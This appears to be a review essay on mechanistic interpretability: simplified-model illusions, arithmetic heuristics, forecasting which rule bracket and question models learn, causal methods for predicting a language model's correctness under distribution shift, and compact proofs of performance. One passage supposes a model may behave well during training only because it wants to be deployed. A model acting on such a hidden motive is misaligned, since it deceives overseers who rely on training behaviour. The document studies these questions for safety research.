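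The choice of task may have helped as well. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because its mechanisms for them are likely to be clearer. Another model may not have the same mechanism. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping set-up on open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

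### Simplified models that stop matching the original

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists poor performance on data from a changed source as the limitation of mechanistic interpretability. One cause is that researchers usually simplify a network before working out what algorithm it uses, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. Their explanation can describe the simplified version perfectly and still be wrong about the original network.

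In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified models on new data. They trained two-layer Transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model had to find the most recent opening bracket that was still unmatched. Its first attention head appeared to calculate the depth at each position (the number of brackets still open). The second then looked for the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

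A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it could attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head by reducing its keys and queries from 32 dimensions to as few as four, which they chose using 1,000 training strings. On new strings whose patterns of opening and closing had occurred in training, the four-dimensional version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

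The simplified version seems to have kept coarse information about depth and lost some of the detail. It clearly kept whether the depth was odd or even. Even if a head had only that information about each depth, it could be enough on some strings, though not on others.

| String so far | Depth after each symbol | Latest opening bracket at the current depth | Latest opening bracket at any odd depth |
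|---|---|---|---|
| `([]` | 1, 2, 1 | `(` | `(` |
| `([{}]` | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | `(` | `{` |

Both strings should continue with `)`. The head that distinguishes only odd from even gets the first string right, along with every other string nested at most two deep. It gets the second string wrong because it attends to a bracket two levels too deep. Friedman and colleagues found this type of error in their simplified models, which often attended to a position an even number of places from the correct one.

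A simplified model can also do better than the original on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second head's attention weights with a single weight of 1 on the position it attended to most. This barely changed the predictions on unfamiliar patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have expected too much of the original. Similarly, the isolated circuit for names makes the full model look better than it is when a prompt repeats both names.

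Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models that predicted the next character of a computer program. They trained these on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models matched the originals less well on the new languages. The drop was largest when they simplified a head that helps the model repeat a word used earlier in the program. The simplified model made the same prediction as the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in another language. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, perhaps because the surrounding characters are often enough to predict them. Deeper nesting within Java produced no noticeable gap.

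A simplification that works on one kind of new data may fail on another. Fitting it to more varied data might help, but the usual methods would still discard directions in which activations vary only a little, and those directions could matter for rare inputs. Unlike with modular addition, researchers can't check every input to a model that reads programs, so they have to choose which new inputs to check, and their results are most reliable for similar inputs.

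### Many partial rules for one sum

All these explanations assume that there is a reasonably short algorithm to find, but arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this. A child who learns to subtract in columns uses one procedure for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models instead combine many heuristics, each of which covers only some sums.

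One study covered four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It used only numbers that the models read and write as single tokens, which for its main model, Llama3-8B, meant numbers up to 1,000. A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward blocks accounted for 96% of that model's performance by the study's measure. The heads moved information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the later feed-forward blocks computed the answer.

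Within each of those later blocks, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each was active and found that many followed simple patterns. One neuron was strongly active for subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. It was active for 226 − 68 but could not have picked out 158 by itself.

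Several such rules can together give an exact answer. The first rule in this table describes that neuron, and the other two are invented to show how the rules could combine.

| When the rule applies | Numbers it favours | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is from 150 to 180 | 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The two numbers end in 6 and 8 | Those ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
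| The answer is from 140 to 165 | 140 to 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for 226 − 68 | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 gets a point from all three rules, so it has the highest score. No rule performs the subtraction exactly. A neuron could use the rough sizes of the two numbers to detect that the answer falls in a certain range, and the last digit of the answer depends only on their last digits.

The same rules fail on 236 − 68. The answer is 168, so the third rule no longer applies. The other two rules give 158, 168 and 178 two points each, so the choice among them is random. A real model has many more rules and may have one that breaks the tie. But it will make mistakes wherever its rules are too sparse, and a person who had only seen it get 226 − 68 right would have no reason to expect them.

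The main alternative to this account is trigonometric. Gurnee and colleagues cite research in which language models arranged numbers in a helix, which suits addition methods like the Clock algorithm. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, a number's position around the turn gives its last digit and its position along the length of the helix gives its size. In related work, Zhou and colleagues found that models answer addition problems using wave-like patterns in their activations. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but think it describes part of a more complex mechanism, and they point out that those models had received extra training on arithmetic.

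The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. A neuron that is active for answers from 150 to 180 could be responding to a position along the line, and one active for answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the circle. McCracken and colleagues described the units of modular-addition networks in much this way. Prediction depends on whether the model first computes a single representation of the answer that works for every pair of numbers. If it does, problems with the same answer should mostly succeed or fail together. If each heuristic depends separately on the two numbers, the model might get 226 − 68 right and 301 − 143 wrong, even though both equal 158.

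A finite set of heuristics is an algorithm by Eberle and colleagues' definition, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two. A complete list of heuristics, with their strengths, would therefore support predictions as well as any other description. A model using only the three rules in the table should answer 226 − 68 correctly but be unreliable on 236 − 68, where its wrong answers should end in 8. A model that correctly carried out ordinary column subtraction would make no errors. A list of heuristics can also be used to predict how damage to a model will affect its answers. Nikankin and colleagues ablated the neurons for each type of heuristic and compared 100 sums that the heuristic covers with 100 that it does not. They conclude that the combined heuristics explain most of the model's accuracy.

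The list is difficult to apply to new inputs because it is long and approximate. It contains 3,200 neurons for each operation in the main model. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to at least one type of heuristic, but they counted a match when the sums that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those that the heuristic predicted. A neuron could therefore match a heuristic and still often be active on sums that the heuristic didn't predict. This may not matter for explaining average accuracy, but the answer to a single sum can depend on a few neurons near the edges of their ranges. The researchers also identified the circuit using only sums that the model had answered correctly. When numbers are too long to fit in one token, the model has to produce the answer in pieces, and the list is no evidence that the same heuristics would be enough.

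### Predicting from beliefs and motives

If the algorithms of large models are too long to write down, it might be better to predict the models' behaviour from what they believe and want, as people do with one another. Some researchers have proposed doing this systematically, an approach they call developmental cognitive interpretability. They want to know whether a model will behave safely in situations too dangerous to test, and they think a full account of its internals may not arrive in time.

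The same behaviour can come from different motives. A model may behave well during training because it has good aims, or because it wants people to deploy it. The proposal is therefore to study how motives develop during training, rather than to infer them from the finished model's behaviour alone. It depends on four assumptions:

1. A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has some structure.
2. A small number of interpretable quantities, such as the strength of each motive, capture that structure.
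3. Researchers can predict how these quantities develop from information about the training, without examining the trained model.
4. Relations learned from similar models also hold for new training procedures and new situations.

The evidence so far comes from small networks that move through a maze. Researchers trained each network to reach one kind of object, such as black plus signs, and then another, such as red circles. They then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the network went to. Networks trained on red diamonds often went to other red objects, while those trained on blue crosses often went to other crosses.

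There were 24 combinations of colour and shape, which make 276 possible pairs. The researchers gave each object a value v and assumed that a network chooses A over B with probability

e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B)).

With this formula, the 24 values determine all 276 probabilities. The formula also requires that if a network prefers A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, it prefers A to C by 6 to 1. The networks could have violated this condition, but the values described their choices well. The researchers also developed a way to calculate the values from the sequence of training goals, and it successfully predicted the choices of networks trained on held-out sequences.

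This is a prediction about new inputs, and nobody had to find an algorithm inside the networks to make it. But the predictions cover only one kind of choice between objects with familiar colours and shapes. The researchers have not yet tested the third and fourth assumptions directly on language models, and they acknowledge that language models can behave very differently under different conditions. If a motive appears only in certain contexts, it needs a separate value for each context, and the list of values could become as unwieldy as the list of heuristics for arithmetic.

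## Forecasting behaviour from model internals

Researchers predicted the maze networks' choices from their training goals, without examining the networks' internals. To test whether internals help, researchers can take models that score similarly on a standard test but behave differently on new data. They can then try to predict each model's behaviour on the new data from its internals on familiar inputs.

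Such models are easy to produce by accident. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

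McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, made of sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which wrongly suggests that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. The range was even wider, from 4% to 76%, for pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Although the training sentences were ordinary English, not selected to make the shortcuts work, nobody could have predicted from a copy's score of about 84% how it would treat swapped sentences.

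### Three rules for unfamiliar brackets

Li and colleagues created this situation deliberately with their bracket strings, which fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule. They trained 270 Transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 models, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution.

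The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were not properly nested. The counting rule accepts all of them and the nesting rule rejects all of them, so the share that a model rejects shows which rule it is closer to. Sixty-six models accepted every string, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 18 judged the strings by their first symbol, the heuristic that no model used in-distribution, and so rejected the 55% or so that begin with a closing bracket. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. One-layer models trained with weight decay often seemed to use the heuristic for part of training, but they all ended up counting.

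Only models with two or three layers came close to following the nesting rule. Twenty-eight of them rejected at least 90% of the strings, and three rejected them all. Li and colleagues conclude from how the models cluster that a model either follows a rule or does not, with little in between. Their results support this better for one-layer models than for two-layer ones. Of the 90 two-layer models, 15 rejected at least 90% of the strings, about two rejected fewer than 20%, and more than 70 fell in between. A model that mostly follows the nesting rule may therefore still accept many strings that break it.

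### Heads that mark violations

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its heads distribute their attention at the end of a string, where the model gives its answer. Position j is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point (o(j) < c(j)). A properly nested string has no violations. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violation is at or above some threshold and its attention to every other position is below it, or the other way round. The head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

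The two main types of attention head were violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violations, and sign-matching heads, which attend more to the positions that match the last one. Sign-matching heads therefore attend more to violations only if the string ends in one.

| String | Opened minus closed after each symbol | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
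|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

The first two strings could occur in the training data, but the third could not. Every training string with a violation also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model can reject it by counting brackets, without detecting the violation. The counting rule doesn't require a head that tracks violations, so finding one is a reasonable clue that the model will follow the nesting rule on new strings.

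No hierarchical head appeared in the first layer of any model. This makes sense because a head can detect violations only after an earlier layer has compared the bracket counts up to each position. Among the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as nesting if it rejected more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% were nesting. But only 68% of the nesting models had such a head, so the forecast missed about a third of them. The standard is also lenient, since a model that rejects 60% of the strings counts as nesting even though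 the nesting rule mispredicts its answers on the other 40%.

They also tested forecasts on models that were not used to fit them. They measured the forecasts by AUC-ROC, the chance that a score ranks a random model in the nesting cluster above a random model outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | Models held out at random | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
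|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models had familiar settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. Anyone who trained the models would already know the settings and would not need to examine their internals. In the other column, the settings scored only 0.54 because each held-out group consisted of 30 models with the same depth and weight decay, so these settings could not distinguish one model from another, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. The internals still scored about 0.74 in that column. They carry information about differences that arise from random starting weights and the order of the data, much like the differences between the 100 copies of BERT.

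The attention statistics include the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string and the size of the largest weight. None is defined in terms of violations. A standard statistical method learned to combine them from other models whose behaviour on the new strings was already known, and its forecasts were slightly better than those from hierarchical heads. The forecasts therefore do not depend on understanding what the heads do. This helps anyone who only wants forecasts, but it weakens the case that the forecasts succeed because someone has identified the model's algorithm.

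The method also needs many models to learn from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to apply to larger models, where random variation and individual heads matter less, and where nobody knows in advance which rules to look for.

### Moving the right auxiliary verb

The second test used 79 Transformers with about 19 million weights each, trained to turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. These are the same word in all the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

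Some of the 79 models had a head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question, in at least 80% of the in-distribution sentences. Of the models with such a head, 76% preferred the main auxiliary in new sentences, and 85% of the models with this preference had such a head. The presence of such a head predicted the preference with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. The models' settings could not have helped predict it, because all the models had the same settings.

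The 76% figure should be compared with the accuracy of always forecasting the main-auxiliary rule, which would have been right about 67% of the time. The percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head preferred the main auxiliary, as did about 8 of the 20 without one, for a total of about 53 of the 79.

It is also unclear why the head should indicate the main-auxiliary rule. In the in-distribution sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show the same pattern. The attention pattern in the question task therefore fits either rule equally well, and its success as a predictor is more of a bare correlation than in the bracket task, where a hierarchical head does something that the counting rule does not require.

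### Heads that work against the rule they forecast

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by flattening the attention of every head in a bracket model. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer out-of-distribution strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. Sign-matching heads therefore make models follow the nesting rule less closely, even though they are more common in models that follow it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings, gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

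Sign-matching heads are unlikely to be leftovers from early training, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on new strings. The third string in the table above shows how a malfunction could arise. Every out-of-distribution string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the positions that show the string to be improper. In-distribution, this would do little harm, because counting is enough to reject improper strings.

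Li and colleagues found this reversal when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the out-of-distribution strings. When they sorted heads by in-distribution behaviour, the only kind a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. This may be partly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution switched to consistently attending to violations on the new strings. A forecaster could therefore have used a sign-matching head to predict the rule, but could not have known whether that head would support or suppress it.

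The switching heads also show that descriptions of components can be wrong. A sign-matching head should, by definition, favour the other positions on every out-of-distribution string, but a quarter of these heads did not. The forecast about the whole model was based on these heads, yet it was more reliable than the forecast about the heads themselves.

The effect of ablation in-distribution poorly predicted its effect elsewhere. Flattening all attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on the new strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

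In the question models, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the preference for that auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average, and in-distribution accuracy remained perfect. These heads can therefore be used to predict the rule, but they have no detectable effect for or against it. Li and colleagues treat the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist and do not claim that it is typical.

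### Checking whether a language model still uses its algorithm

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted which of its answers would be correct. They reasoned that a model that uses a certain algorithm to answer familiar prompts correctly is likely to be right on a new prompt if it uses the same algorithm, and likely to be wrong if it does not. They used algorithms that other researchers had already proposed. Because the training data of language models are often unavailable, they defined distribution shift as a change from the prompts on which they located the algorithm.

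One of their five tasks is a version of the name task. A prompt asks for the name that is not repeated in a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name, and it then outputs the name in that position. The first method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to check this variable:

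1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, Huang and colleagues find the part of its activity that stores the position. They do this with distributed alignment search.
2. They run the model on the new prompt and record its activity in that part.
3. They insert this activity into runs on several familiar prompts with other names, and check whether the model now gives the name in the expected position.
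4. The more often it does, the more likely they consider the answer to the new prompt to be correct.

Suppose the new prompt is the one about Anna and Ben, where the answer is the first name. In a familiar prompt about Clara and David, the right answer might be David. Inserting the activity from the new prompt into the familiar one should change the model's answer to Clara. If the answer changes in this way across many familiar prompts, the model has stored the position in the usual place and in a usable form. If it often doesn't, the model probably reached its answer to the new prompt in some other way.

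Huang and colleagues say that one can take the expected position from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Taking it from the prompt means working out the right answer, and anyone who can do that can check what the model wrote. Taking it from the model's answer avoids this, but if the model stored the wrong position and then correctly gave the name in that position, the interventions would all succeed and the wrong answer would get a high score.

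Their second method, value probing, needs no interventions once they have located the variable. They train a simple classifier to read "first" or "second" from the stored activity, again using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence as the score. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.99, they predict that the model's answer is right, and if it gives 0.55, they predict that it may be wrong. Value probing takes much less compute than counterfactual simulation, which requires extra runs of the model for every prediction.

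### Five tasks and ten shifts

The other tasks were to judge whether a price lies between two limits, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and obey an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books. For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate. They compared their methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to the words it wrote) and with probes (classifiers trained on the model's activity to distinguish right answers from wrong ones).

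Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions on eight of the ten shifts. The table shows AUC-ROC for seven of them. The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each shift, which nobody could have picked in advance.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
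| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation ranked a correct answer above a wrong one almost every time, while value probing scored only 0.611 on the same prompts. This may be because a simple classifier can be very confident about activity unlike anything in its training data if that activity lies far from the boundary between "first" and "second".

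Some of the leads in the table are uncertain. On the reworded Harry Potter prompts, counterfactual simulation led by 0.033, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.056 across samples of the data. Its score on the price task depended on how Huang and colleagues measured success. The score was 0.856 when they extracted the model's final yes or no, and 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the model's first words.

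When the Harry Potter passages became longer, counterfactual simulation did clearly worse than a confidence score that used only the words containing the answer (0.860 against 0.931). But the confidence score reached only 0.664 on the original prompts and 0.491 on the reworded ones, so relying on it would have been risky. The longer passages also lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 97% to 96%.

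Confidence may be adequate when a change barely lowers the model's accuracy. In the city task, each prompt began with two example cities, and Huang and colleagues varied the country they came from. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation performed almost equally well, at 0.933 and 0.932. With cities in Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and performance fell to 0.739 for confidence but stayed at 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

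The advantage also depends on how much of the algorithm researchers know. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only algorithm they share is one for picking an option by its position. A model can use that algorithm as usual and still be wrong about the subject. On the original questions, confidence predicted the model's mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 against 0.785).

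### Detecting a departure and forecasting one

Both of Huang and colleagues' methods use the model's activity on the new prompt. They check whether the model is still running the algorithm there, but they do not predict the result. Someone who had only the algorithm would predict the right name for every prompt, because the algorithm always gives it. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names, so this forecast would have been wrong for about one in six of those prompts, and the forecaster could not have told from the algorithm which ones.

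Li and colleagues' forecasts don't use the model's activity on the new strings. In its discussion of earlier work, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes a related distinction between predictions about a model's current run, such as whether the statement it is producing is true, and predictions about its future runs, such as whether it would give the same answer again.

Detection is still useful because an operator could withhold a low-scoring answer or have a person check it. But to learn before release which kinds of prompt will cause trouble, the operator would have to collect such prompts and run the model on them. Once the model has been run, counterfactual simulation helps mainly where checking the answers directly is difficult or expensive.

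### Larger models and harder tasks

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) adapted both methods to two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each program was correct, answering with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers located the part of the model's activity that controls this verdict and used it to predict whether the verdict was right. They fitted the methods on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another.

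| AUC-ROC for the verdict | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the result resembles that of Huang and colleagues. The ordinary probe lost much of its accuracy in a new language, while the two causal methods lost little. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. When Campos and colleagues fitted the methods on competition problems and tested them on practical programming tasks, all the trained methods did slightly worse than guessing for Qwen3-Coder.

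The causal methods were also poor at identifying which verdicts on a single problem were wrong. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, they scored only about 0.62 when comparing programs written for the same problem. Most of their advantage came from identifying problems on which the model tends to misjudge programs. This is useful, but falls short of checking whether the model has carried out an algorithm properly. The "algorithm" here was also just a single variable for the verdict, with no account of how the model reaches it.

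The most troubling result is that activity can control a model's verdict without helping to predict whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the relevant activity between two programs produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, but that activity predicted correctness no better than a randomly chosen part of the same size. In earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, the predictions were better than random. Huang and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. Parts of the activity that gave more successful interventions usually gave better predictions too, but some gave near-perfect interventions and poor predictions. They suggest that a model may compute certain variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A variable that is equally clear in both cases cannot help to distinguish them, even if it controls the answer.

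*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition that comes closer to forecasting. Entrants receive a mathematics problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model would still succeed after certain kinds of change, such as different side lengths in a geometry problem. In early trials with an 8-billion-weight model, a probe on the model's activity was right 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's result had a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

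### Whether prediction needs faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the causes of a model's output. Huang and colleagues think prediction depends on faithfulness, and argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues think an explanation can predict well without being faithful. They compare their forecasts to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance, which can be informative before anyone knows the mechanism.

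Huang and colleagues' results support the claim that causal features usually predict better after a shift, but not the stronger claim that only causal features do. When they reworded the name prompts, a probe on parts of the model's activity that play no role in the algorithm scored 0.749, while the same kind of probe on the position variable scored 0.665. Value probing with the position variable, however, reached 0.805 on the same prompts.

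All types of hierarchical head were about equally strongly associated with the nesting rule, whether they supported or suppressed it. This finding is the closest thing to a direct conflict with the idea that prediction requires causal support, because if it did, the suppressing heads should have been worse predictors.

But the two studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compared many models on the same strings. A feature can work as a predictor there even if the model doesn't use it, provided that the conditions that lead a model to learn the nesting rule also tend to give it that feature. Huang and colleagues compared many prompts given to one model. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so the presence of a head cannot explain why one answer is right and another is wrong. A good predictor has to vary with the model's success from prompt to prompt, and the variables the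 model uses to find its answers are obvious candidates.

I therefore expect unused traces to be most useful for choosing between models with similar training, and causal variables for monitoring a single model. Neither study tests this directly, and the results for gpt-oss show that causal variables can fail at monitoring too. A further weakness of traces is that a change in training could produce them without the rule. Hierarchical heads were already less informative in unfamiliar settings.

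Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to change a model. A developer who knew only that sign-matching heads are associated with the nesting rule might try to strengthen them to make a model follow the rule more closely. According to the ablations, this would probably have the opposite effect.

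## Proofs and estimates that cover every input

A network that uses the same algorithm on new inputs usually runs it only approximately. For example, Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition left out a small part of the variation in their network's scores. The algorithm still determines the network's answer if the remaining errors are small enough. Suppose the algorithm alone would score its answer 10 points above every other candidate. If the rest of the network can change any of those gaps by at most 4 points, the network must give that answer, but if it can change them by 12, the algorithm alone doesn't determine the answer.

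When a network has too many possible inputs to test each one, researchers need an argument that bounds its errors on all of them at once.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, constructed such arguments for small Transformers that find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

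The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The 30 therefore gets about 77% of the attention in the list 30, 29, 5, 2 but only about 53% in the list 30, 29, 29, 29, which gives the right answer a much smaller lead.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a percentage from a network's weights with an argument that this percentage cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does. They tried 102 kinds of proof, including these three.

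| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Use the way attention combines numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Use the whole algorithm | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The second proof saves work because being right about some lists guarantees being right about others. Take the list 5, 40, 17, 12 and any wrong answer, such as 17. Each position pushes the scores towards or away from the wrong answer, by an amount that depends on the number there and the attention it gets. Call these amounts f(5), f(40), f(17) and f(12), ignoring the small effects of order. The network prefers 40 to the wrong answer if their sum is negative. But

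f(5) + f(40) + f(17) + f(12)

is the average of

f(5) + f(40) + f(5) + f(12) and f(17) + f(40) + f(17) + f(12).

If the network is right about the lists (5, 40, 5, 12) and (17, 40, 17, 12), it must also be right about (5, 40, 17, 12). The last number must be the same in all three lists because the head's attention could depend on it. Gross and colleagues therefore had to check only lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each.

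The difference in length between the two proofs grows with the length of the list. According to the formulas for proof length, going from four numbers to ten would make the first proof about 170 billion times longer but the second only about six times longer. The second proof also identifies which lists the networks are certain to get right. It doesn't establish whether they are right on the other 4.7%, although they got nearly all of those right too.

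### Why small errors loosen the guarantee

The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler versions. One such part is a table of weights that determines how much attention each number draws, depending on which number comes last. One pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can replace the table with this pattern alone, but must then assume that whatever the pattern leaves out has the worst possible effect.

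These worst cases add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 and 100 unexplained effects each raise or lower this lead by 0.01. If they all lower it, the lead falls by 1 and the network gets the answer wrong. If their directions are like independent coin tosses, they usually change the lead by a total of around 0.1, and the chance that they wipe it out is about 3 in 10 million. But a proof can't assume this independence. In a deeper network, each layer may also magnify the errors from the previous layer.

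Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with only one layer. The table of attention weights is a product of several smaller tables. When they simplified each of these and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

A proof can give a better guarantee if it accounts for how the errors are related. For example, two effects may depend on the same number, and a proof that ignores this lets the number take a different value in each, which can't happen in a real list. Correcting for this raised the guarantee of one short proof from 34.9% to 70.2%. Guarantees were also better for networks in which the single attention pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy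 and simplicity, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used them this way on permutation networks.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors don't build up. If so, short proofs will remain weak even for well-understood algorithms. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

### Outputs too rare to find by testing

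The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on proofs, is trying to develop such arguments to estimate a network's behaviour by reasoning from its structure. ARC calls the results mechanistic estimates, to distinguish them from estimates made by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the results. A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, but making one doesn't require assuming the worst about everything unexplained.

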